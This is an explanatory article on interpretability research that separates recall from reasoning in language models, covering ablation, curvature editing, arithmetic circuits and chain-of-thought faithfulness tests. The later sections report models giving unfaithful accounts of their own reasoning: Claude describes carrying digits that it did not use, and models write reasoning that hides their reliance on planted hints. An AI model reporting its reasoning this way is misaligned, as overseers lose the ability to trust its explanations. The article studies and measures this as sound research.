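The random ablation control shows that the larger losses weren't just a result of damaging the model. But those losses were modest. If the researchers used the same 30 prompts per group for this test, a loss of 15 percentage points is only four or five prompts. Most of the recall ability survived, either because other components could supply the same answers or because the researchers had missed some of the components involved in recall.

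The paper reports experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although its abstract describes a consistent pattern in Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models. Its conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as future work. Of the model's 28 layers, those that consistently specialised in reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while the recall layers ranged from 3 to 25. This doesn't match the abstract, which places recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the deeper ones.

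As with the prompts used to find the reasoning direction, a model could easily answer some of these reasoning prompts from memory. One recall prompt asks for the capital of France. The matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe, and asks which continent Paris is in. Other reasoning prompts, taken from linguistics competitions, were much better for separating reasoning from recall. They gave a few sentences in a language such as Chickasaw with English translations, and the model had to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. This would be hard to do by recall if the language is rare in the training data. These puzzles come close to testing whether a model can find a rule for itself, but the researchers didn't compare them with puzzles that state the rule, so the ablation doesn't separate finding a rule from applying one.

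Ablation also doesn't show what a component does. If silencing a head lowers accuracy on factual questions, the head may have supplied the facts, helped the model read the question, or helped it choose between a stored answer and one it reached in its written reasoning.

### Sorting weights by curvature

When researchers search for components by comparing two groups of questions, differences between the groups affect which components they find. Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire avoided this problem by starting from the weights. They reasoned that weights a model uses for only a few texts are likely to store those texts, while weights it uses for many texts are likely to serve a more general purpose.

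They used the curvature of the loss, which influence functions also take into account, to measure how widely the model uses its weights. A direction is flat if moving the weights along it hardly raises the loss.

The method works on one weight matrix W at a time. In an MLP, such a matrix turns an input vector a into an output vector Wa. The researchers ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text and recorded each input a, along with the gradient g, which shows how the loss would change if the matrix's output changed slightly. They then calculated two averages:

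A = mean of aaᵀ

G = mean of ggᵀ

A describes which patterns tend to occur in the inputs, and G describes which changes in the output tend to matter. Each can be broken down into eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to each other, with an eigenvalue showing how strong each one is. Let vⱼ be the input directions, with strengths μⱼ, and uᵢ the output directions, with strengths λᵢ. K-FAC estimates the curvature for each pair as

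curvature of pair (i, j) = λᵢ × μⱼ

A pair therefore has high curvature if its input pattern is common and its output has a strong effect on the loss. Every weight matrix can be written as a sum of such pairs:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The coefficient Cᵢⱼ shows how strongly the matrix converts input pattern j into output i. The researchers ranked the pairs by curvature, kept the highest until they had at least 60% of the total, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. Suppose the output strengths are 5 and 1 and the input strengths are 2 and 1. Multiplying them gives the four pairs curvatures of 10, 5, 2 and 1, which add up to 18. The first pair has 56% of the total and the first two have 83%, so the researchers would keep those two and drop the others.

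For OLMo-2 7B, the researchers edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. The edit needs no list of texts to forget, but the researchers used known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to remove.

### Why memorised texts are sharp alone and flat together

Earlier research linked memorisation to high curvature, whereas Merullo and colleagues looked for it in the flat directions. The two findings are compatible because the earlier studies measured curvature for one example at a time, while Merullo and colleagues averaged it over many texts. If a model has memorised a telephone number, a small change to the weights that store it can make the model get it wrong, so the loss on that text rises sharply. The same change makes no difference to most other texts, so the average curvature is low.

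Suppose there are 1,000 texts. One direction in the weights stores a telephone number that appears in only one of them, and has a curvature of 100 for that text and 0 for the rest. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every text. For the text with the telephone number, the memory direction is 100 times as sharp as the grammar direction. Averaged over all the texts, its curvature is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1, a tenth of the grammar direction's.

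The model's activations fit this explanation. In one later layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, and the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

An experiment with image classifiers gives cleaner evidence because it is clear what they had to memorise. The researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a classifier can learn only by remembering each image. Removing the flat directions cut the share of these images that the classifier gave their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share it labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edit therefore removed most of the recall and left the ability to recognise objects intact.

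### What survives the edit in a language model

The results for OLMo-2 7B are less clear. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on five types of task, with an example of each.

| Type of task | Share of accuracy kept | Example, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0% → 72.0% |
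| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | PopQA: 80.7% → 59.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% | Historical quotations: 99.9% → 16.1% |

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. General damage may therefore account for some of the drop in task performance, but it can't explain why performance fell so much more on some tasks than on others.

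Recitation fell the most, including for quotations that the researchers hadn't used in designing the edit. They compared their method with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off. BalancedSubnet worked about as well on passages like those in its list, but afterwards the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The flat directions therefore seem to contain something that memorised passages have in common, whatever their content.

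The TriviaQA test used the same questions with and without a relevant article in the prompt, a kind of control that the studies of the reasoning direction lacked. With the article, the model kept 95% of its accuracy after the weights were removed. Without it, the model kept 83%, falling from 78.0% to 64.8%. The topic and wording of the questions can't explain this difference. The model evidently relied more on the removed weights when it had to recall the facts.

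Some of the logic tests are weak evidence that the edit spared logical reasoning, because the model did little better than guessing even before it. In one, the model has to work out who ends up with which object after seven people swap theirs. It scored 15.2% before the edit and 16.8% after, when guessing would give about 14%. A test about who is lying and who is telling the truth is stronger evidence. The model scored 82.4% before the edit and 82.8% after, when guessing would give 50%, so it could do the task and the edit didn't harm its performance. The tests measure whether a model can apply rules it already knows or finds in the prompt, so they don't show that first-principles reasoning would also survive the edit.

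Flat directions are also a better sign of rare use than of recall. The edited model answered common types of factual question, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as before, but its accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%. It could also still recite the opening of the US Constitution. If thousands of texts contain the same passage, the weights that store it affect the loss on all of them, so the average curvature for those weights may no longer be low. Conversely, a skill the model seldom needs might lie in a flat direction even though it isn't a stored answer.

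Two later methods use flat (low-curvature) directions for a different purpose. *CrispEdit* (2026) edits a model's knowledge in these directions to avoid disturbing its other abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) restricts further training to them, and its tests include mathematical reasoning and programming as well as forgetting. Its success supports the view that other abilities depend little on the flat directions. But it also suggests that a model can learn new skills there. If so, losing an ability when the flat directions are removed doesn't prove that the ability was recall.

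### Two explanations for the loss of arithmetic

The edit harmed arithmetic even more than factual recall. In one GSM8K problem, the model had to add the sheep in three cities. Both the original and edited models correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using the same steps and wording. The original model then gave the correct total of 260, while the edited one gave 220. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* concludes from this and similar cases that most of the drop in performance on mathematics problems comes from calculation errors, while the surrounding reasoning remains intact.

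One explanation is that the model had stored sums as facts and the edit removed them. A table of all two-digit sums would take up only a tiny part of a model with seven billion weights. Goodfire notes that people also rely on memorised multiplication tables for mental arithmetic.

The other explanation is that the model computes sums with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. Most text contains no arithmetic, so the weights involved would have low average curvature even if they carried out a general procedure. Merullo and colleagues consider both explanations without choosing between them. Research tracing arithmetic circuits inside language models gives some support to the second.

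The BalancedSubnet results show that a model can lose much of its ability to recite text while keeping most of its arithmetic ability. BalancedSubnet lowered accuracy on GSM8K only from 67.5% to 61.0%. But it was trained to remove particular passages and may have left memorized sums intact, so this result is also inconclusive.

A better test would use random sums of ten-digit numbers, because there are too many for a model to store every answer. If a model could add them before the edit but not after, the edit must have damaged more than a table of complete answers. It could still have removed stored sums of single digits, which adding by carrying also requires. One could check by asking for those sums separately. If the edited model still answered 15 for 6 + 9 but could no longer add long numbers, it would have lost part of the procedure.

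### What opposite deficits can prove

Neuropsychologists have long faced a similar problem when studying brain damage. Suppose a patient can no longer remember names but can still do sums. The two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain, or remembering names may be harder, so that any mild damage affects it first. A second patient who remembers names but can't do sums makes the explanation based on difficulty much less plausible. This pattern, in which different kinds of damage impair each ability while sparing the other, is called a double dissociation.

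The curvature edit provides only half of a double dissociation, because it removes recitation and spares logic. Recitation may be the more fragile ability. To recite a passage in the main test, the model has to get 48 tokens in a row right. If damage lowered its accuracy to 95% per token, it would complete only about 0.95⁴⁸ = 9% of the passages, while its accuracy on a task with a one-word answer would fall only slightly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the historical quotations needed only eight tokens. At 95% per token, the model would still complete about two thirds of them, but it completed 16%.

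A double dissociation would also require an edit that removes logic and spares recitation. Removing the sharpest directions would probably damage recitation too, since reciting also requires general language abilities. If recitation depends on the parts that logic uses, plus some of its own, there may be no way to damage logic alone. The lack of a double dissociation would then be better evidence of how the abilities overlap than of whether they differ.

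Fartale and colleagues report losses in both directions, 15% in one and 14% in the other, so it is unlikely that one group of prompts was simply easier to disrupt. However, the effects are small, and the two groups also differ in ways other than whether they require recall.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a double dissociation between language and physics. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct how heat ageing affects a rubber band. Silencing neurons linked to language left the physics correct but made the grammar go wrong, and silencing neurons linked to physical reasoning did the reverse. This doesn't separate reasoning from recall, because the model could have reached its wrong conclusions by losing facts about rubber.

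Even a convincing double dissociation doesn't prove that two abilities have separate systems. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut analysed an artificial neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections made it worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse. Yet the network used both sets for every word. The double dissociation arose because the two kinds of word relied on these shared connections to different degrees. Concrete words had richer meanings in the network, so they depended more on the connections that refined a word's meaning.

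Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose removal would imitate two speech disorders. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak haltingly and with little grammar, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Despite these differences, the two sets shared 517 heads across the models and tasks, about three times the 165 expected by chance. The sets were also specific to a task. Heads whose removal caused one disorder in a task about the story of Cinderella rarely had that effect in a task about making a sandwich. A set of "recall heads" found with questions about capital cities might likewise do little to explain how a model recalls sums.

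*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damage to MLPs often makes a model's output vague or formulaic, or makes it drift from the prompt. A model in this state would do badly on factual questions even if its stored facts were intact. This is unlikely to be the main cause in the curvature experiment, because the model did well on open-book questions, and a model that drifted from the prompt would have failed those too.

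For many purposes, an investigator may only want to know how much an answer depends on weights that the model rarely uses for anything else, not whether recall and inference have separate systems. The curvature edit gives some information about this for groups of questions, but it is a poor test of a single answer. If the edited model no longer gives 95 for 36 + 59, it may have lost either the stored sum or the ability to add. If it still gives 95, it may still be recalling the sum, because the sum was so common that the weights behind it weren't flat and survived the edit.

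## Following the computation inside the model

To find out how a model gets from 36 + 59 to 95, researchers need to know what its components do, which ablation alone doesn't show. They look for the circuit that produces the answer and try to work out what each component passes to the next. If one component carries the last digit of 36, they should be able to change that digit inside the model and predict the new answer.

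### How researchers establish a circuit

The basic experiment is activation patching, which Studdiford and Lupyan used on attention heads. While the model works on 36 + 59, researchers replace one component's output with its output for another sum, such as 21 + 17. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the component's effect as

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

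where M measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. Researchers usually calculate M from logits, the scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. If the logit for 95 is 6 points above the logit for 38 in the normal run and only 1 point above it after patching, the component's effect is 5.

This shows that a component matters, but not which later components use its output. Path patching replaces only what one component sends to one other component. A large model has too many connections to test each one this way, so researchers often estimate all the effects at once from gradients.

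They then test the whole candidate circuit. Removing it should destroy the ability. Keeping only the circuit, and replacing the activity of everything else with averages, should preserve the ability. Researchers often express the second result as a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (circuit only − everything replaced) / (whole model − everything replaced)

Suppose the whole model scores 1.0 on some performance measure, a model with everything replaced scores 0.2, and the circuit alone scores 0.84. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8.

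A circuit can pass both tests even if the researchers have misunderstood what its components do. They can check their explanation much better by trying to predict which wrong answer a change will produce.

### Addition on a circle

The clearest case is a network so small that researchers could explain nearly everything it does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Clocks do the same with 12, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them.

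The model soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on unseen questions. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late improvement grokking.

The trained network adds by turning numbers into angles. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and does the same for b. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

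cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Going all the way round the circle leads back to the start, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. For each possible answer c, it calculates

cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single value of k, the margin would be tiny, because some wrong answer would always score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network therefore adds up the waves for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). They reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel out elsewhere.

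This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network clearly worse. When Nanda and colleagues instead removed all the other frequencies, its loss fell by 70%, so the parts of the logits their explanation left out were, on balance, making the network's predictions worse.

Knowing the final algorithm also let them trace how it had developed, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when they keep only the five frequencies, and measures how well the trigonometric algorithm works on its own. Excluded loss is the network's error on the training questions when they remove those frequencies, and measures how well it can do from stored answers.

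| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network relied less and less on stored answers but did as well as before on the training questions. Its answers alone would not have revealed the change. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, seems to have caused it, because the trigonometric algorithm works with smaller weights than storing answers does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never switched to the algorithm.

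This is unusually good evidence that a network can change from recall to rule-based inference. Nobody gave the network the algorithm, but training built it into the weights. The finished network just applies it to each new question, so this isn't evidence of first-principles reasoning.

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that some small transformers learn a different method for the same task, which researchers have named "Pizza", instead of the "Clock" method above. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) fully verifies how a small transformer adds numbers of several digits. Nobody has done anything this complete for a large language model.

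### Heuristics and helices

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit of heads and MLPs had a faithfulness of 0.96. Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to calculate correctly.

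Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the operands was in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this sort. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised answers or a robust algorithm.

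Such heuristics can still give an exact answer in combination. If some neurons boost numbers from 150 to 159 and others boost numbers that end in 8, only 158 gets a boost from both. Each heuristic applies to many questions, so combining them is closer to rule-based inference than to recall, although none of the rules is the rule for subtraction.

The score of 0.96 is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers tested only questions that the models answered correctly, and they measured how close the right answer's logit came to the highest logit, not how often the circuit alone got the answer right.

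Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and Llama3.1-8B. They found that they could describe a model's activations for a number a quite well by combining

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term is a straight line and the others are circles. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase.

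Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. The total is 1.5 turns, which ends at half a turn, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the total is 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn, the position of 95. The neighbouring number 94 is only 3.6 degrees from 95 on that circle, but it is 36 degrees away on the circle with period 10 and on the opposite side of the circle with period 2. The smaller periods therefore help separate neighbouring answers, much as the extra frequencies do in the small network.

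In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for both numbers to the equals sign, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a different sum and replaced its activations for one number with those from the original sum. This raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, while patching in a fitted polynomial curve raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no comparable effect. The model evidently uses the information in the helix when it adds. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by only 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the full activations, so the representation of numbers probably has other parts too.

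The two accounts partly overlap. For example, a neuron that is active for every sum ending in 5 follows a heuristic, and its activity is also a wave with period 10. Both accounts have to allow for mistakes, since GPT-J got only 80.5% of the two-digit sums right.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has 30 million artificial neurons, called features, of which only a few hundred are active at any token. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 9".

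For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, whose lines show how much each active feature contributes to later ones and to the answer. They remove the less important features and group similar ones. The graph describes the substitute model, so they test it by changing features in Claude itself.

The graph for 36 + 59 has several parallel paths. One works with approximate sizes, going from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for a sum near 92. Another goes from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to a feature for that pair of digits, and then to "the sum ends in 5". Another path works at a precision between these two. Together, the paths favour 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

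The feature for the pair of digits works like an entry in an addition table. Some intermediate step of this kind is necessary, for a mathematical reason. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, and here its input is a contribution from the left number plus a contribution from the right number. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" had to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. If p is the contribution from the left number and q the contribution from the right, then

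[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

Both brackets on the left would have to exceed the threshold and neither bracket on the right could, which is impossible if the totals are equal. The model therefore can't turn two separate numbers into a general feature for their sum in a single step.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activity of chosen features. When they reversed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. When they reversed the features for the final 9, Claude answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The experiments strongly support a separate path for the last digit, but the researchers can't yet predict exactly what every change to that path will do.

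Claude also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when Claude was completing a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of the article, 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, Claude's answer changed to 1998. Claude could have memorised this citation, but its answer still depended on an addition. In another prompt, (4 + 5) × 3, it used the 9 from the addition to get 27.

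None of the paths involves carrying, the method Claude said it had used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding developed separately.

According to the graph, Claude recalled that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5 and combined this with an estimate of the sum's size. This may be one reason curvature editing harmed arithmetic, since a model that never stored a whole sum may still depend on stored facts about digits.

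### Two-step facts

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Claude could have used a stored link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have retrieved the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. The two-step method is mostly retrieval, but it also requires using the result of one retrieval to start the next.

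The attribution graph contains both routes. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour Austin. The other runs alongside it, directly from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led Claude to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led Claude to give an answer that wasn't a capital.

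In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland while Claude worked on the question about Dallas. Claude then answered Sacramento, the capital of California. Claude must be able to use the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital, because a stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer.

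The swap doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original answer. The direct route might have been enough to produce Austin on its own, but it might also be partly an artefact of the method, because each transcoder feature can affect all later layers, which tends to shorten chains of steps. In a graph about Copenhagen, for example, Ameisen and colleagues found that a chain of seven steps shrank to one layer when they used a cross-layer transcoder instead of a separate transcoder for each layer.

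*cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes experiments on an artificial network whose steps the researchers knew. A cross-layer transcoder could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the network's outputs. So a graph that shows only a shortcut isn't good evidence that the model skipped the intermediate step.

### Computing the right answer and giving the wrong one

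When a model is tested on real facts, it is hard to find out whether its training data contained a shortcut, and a right answer could come from either recall or computation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by training small transformers from scratch on data in which 5% of the answers were wrong.

One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, some of which had wrong answers that differed from the right ones in every digit. For instance, the data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. The model could reproduce 7143 only by memorising it. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the wrong answers in the data and also got nearly all new sums right.

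The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers in its training data. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the right answer to almost all the questions that had wrong answers in that data. It began to memorise those wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps. The small network that learned to add on a circle memorised first, perhaps because it had much less data. Nanda and colleagues found that the delay before their network generalised disappeared when they gave it enough examples.

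Du and colleagues then looked at how the finished model handled the questions whose wrong answers it had memorised. They converted its activations at each layer into an answer, as if that layer were the last, and checked the first digit. One layer before the end, this gave the right digit for about 50% of the questions and the memorised wrong digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model was still partly computing the correct sum before giving the memorised answer.

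Another model answered questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, it had to find that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. A model that has memorised a wrong answer to the whole question could give that answer without identifying Drew. Yet when the researchers removed the information identifying the mentor from the model's activations, it became much less likely to give the memorised answer. The effect on correct answers to new questions was even larger. The model seems to have used the intermediate result to help find the stored answer.

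In the addition model, memorisation worked by making small exceptions in neurons that already helped with adding. For example, the model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, although the correct answer is 7564. The activity of the neuron that mattered most for this fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards on that sum, but its response to other sums kept broadly the same pattern. When the researchers put back MLP activations from before memorisation, the model lost most of its memorised answers but could still add.

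These were tiny models with a single task each, and a large language model may store exceptions differently. But the experiments show a weakness in two common kinds of evidence. Finding the right intermediate result inside a model doesn't show that the final answer came from it, since this model partly computed 5485 and then answered 7143. And if disrupting a computation changes the answer, the model may still have recalled that answer, because the recall may depend on the computation.

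In the example of Adam's crush, an investigator therefore has to check separately whether the model found the mentor, whether it used the mentor to find the next person, and whether a stored answer replaced the result. The final answer can be memorised even if the model did some of the steps.

### How much the tracing leaves out

Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, but they cite no source. The figures for Anthropic's method depend on the measure. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a smaller 18-layer model with their best transcoder and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. They tested prompts on which the original model was right but not very confident, and the token stayed the same for half of them.

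Individual attribution graphs include correction terms that make the output match the original model's exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. In one example, the interpretable features accounted for 80% of the influence on other features and on the answer, and for 61% by a stricter measure that favours complete explanations. Removing less important features to make a graph readable lowers these figures further. The graphs predict the effects of changes fairly well one layer later, but much less well over many layers.

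Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from that quarter. Addition is also unusually easy to study because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, whereas they can't test a feature that represents, say, a medical diagnosis on every relevant input.

Attention is probably the most serious gap in the graphs for anyone trying to detect recall. The graphs show what information an attention head moves, but not why it attends where it does. When Claude picked the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph showed that it answered B because the features for B were active at the correct option. It didn't show how Claude had identified 1945 as correct, which is the step that would use a stored fact. Barez and colleagues describe 2026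 work that trains models to attend to far fewer tokens, which makes the graphs simpler and easier to analyse.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits back from a probe instead of from the next token in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. One of the probes distinguishes questions that require combining facts from questions that require only one, much like Hong's reasoning direction. On this probe's prompts, removing features that mattered only for the next token changed the token in 92% of cases but hardly changed the probe's score. Removing features that mattered only for the probe mostly lowered its score and left the token unchanged. A model can therefore contain a clear signal that a question requires reasoning while producing its answer largely through other features.

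Because the graphs are incomplete, finding a step in one and confirming it with an intervention is much stronger evidence than not finding it. The model may have retrieved a stored answer that the graph doesn't show, either through attention or through the part of the computation that the correction terms cover. Each graph also explains only one token, and a model that reasons at length may write thousands before it answers.

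## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model that has stored 95 as the answer to 36 + 59 can write "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before giving it. Its training data contain many worked sums, so it can produce the working as easily as the answer, and every line will be correct. Like Claude's mistaken account of carrying the 1, a written derivation shows that the model can write these steps, but not that it used them to reach the answer.

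Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an unfaithful one. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. An analysis of the model's internal computation found that it had worked backward from the hint to get 0.8. Checking that value with a calculator might expose a case like this, but it wouldn't expose one where the steps fitted to the hint happen to be correct.

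Researchers change the written reasoning or the prompt and see whether the answer changes too. These tests can help show whether a model recalled its answer or worked it out, but not where its method came from, since the model may have memorised the derivation.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The simplest test is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and ask for the answer. If the model gives the same answer after a tenth of the text as after all of it, it didn't need the rest. It may have recalled the answer, or it may have finished the calculation internally before writing it out.

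When a test removes a model's written reasoning, it must also make the model answer immediately, or the model can reason again in its answer. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removed all the reasoning on problems from AIME 2025. When the models could write freely, OLMo-3.1-32B still solved 28% of the problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46%. When they had to complete a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is", neither solved any. When allowed to write freely, the models had evidently worked the problems out in the space meant for the answer. The zero scores are also evidence against simple recall, because a model with ready access to stored answers should have given some of them immediately.

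Results from one kind of problem don't carry over to others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do well without it, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of the field, how much an answer depends on the written reasoning varies more with how much computation the problem requires and how the model was trained than with the model's size.

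### Inserting an error

A tester can also change "6 + 9 = 15" to "6 + 9 = 16" in the model's reasoning and let the model continue. If the model answers 96, it used the altered line. If it answers 95, it may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly coped with changes to their written reasoning but reasoned less efficiently afterwards. A model that uses extra words to correct an error has taken the text into account, so a correct answer after such a change is poor evidence that the text did not affect the answer.

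*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting the text short tests whether the model needs it, while inserting an error tests whether the text can mislead the model. A model might be able to add 36 and 59 without writing anything, yet still answer 96 after reading the inserted error "6 + 9 = 16".

A third approach changes the model's weights instead of the text. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes making a model unlearn the information in one reasoning step and then measuring the effect on its answer. If unlearning 6 + 9 = 15 made the model get 36 + 59 wrong, the answer would seem to depend on that fact, provided the unlearning hadn't damaged the model's arithmetic more generally.

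### Planting a hint

Hint tests put an answer in the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) added a sentence in which the user tentatively suggests an answer. The researchers kept the cases where the model was wrong without the hint and right with it, and its reasoning never mentioned the hint. In most of these cases, the hint probably changed the answer, although the reasoning reads like an independent solution.

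Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a set of these tests using six kinds of hint. When models used a hint, the rate at which they mentioned it was often below 20%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised this rate at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. For example, a hint might prompt a model to look for a mistake, find it and then solve the problem properly. The written solution would then be a real derivation, even though it didn't mention the hint.

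A remembered answer could influence a model in the same way as a hint, since both are available before the reasoning starts. But a researcher can delete a hint from the prompt and compare the results, which is much harder to do with a memory. Hint tests show that models can write a justification for an answer they didn't derive, but they don't show how often models do this for answers they remember.

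### Planting a false memory

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang and colleagues planted false answers in models' weights. They used only questions that a model already answered correctly, so that a wrong answer would probably be due to their intervention. Most were multiple-choice, on subjects ranging from mathematics to history.

To interfere with the reasoning, they let the model write its chain of thought, added a misleading cue (for example, that a reliable expert suggests the answer is B) and let it continue. They call the share of cases in which this worked the reasoning perturbation success rate:

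R-PSR = (answers that match the cue) / (all questions)

To interfere with memory, they trained the model to give a particular wrong answer straight after the question, with no reasoning in between. They then asked the question again and let the model reason normally. This gives the retrieval perturbation success rate:

T-PSR = (answers that match the planted one) / (all questions)

The post-hoc explanation rate counts only the cases where the reasoning also argues for the planted answer:

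PER = (planted answers that the reasoning supports) / (all questions)

Suppose a model gives the planted answer to 30 out of 100 questions, and its reasoning supports that answer in 24 of them. Its T-PSR is 0.30 and its PER is 0.24. In the other six cases, the reasoning doesn't lead to the answer the model gives.

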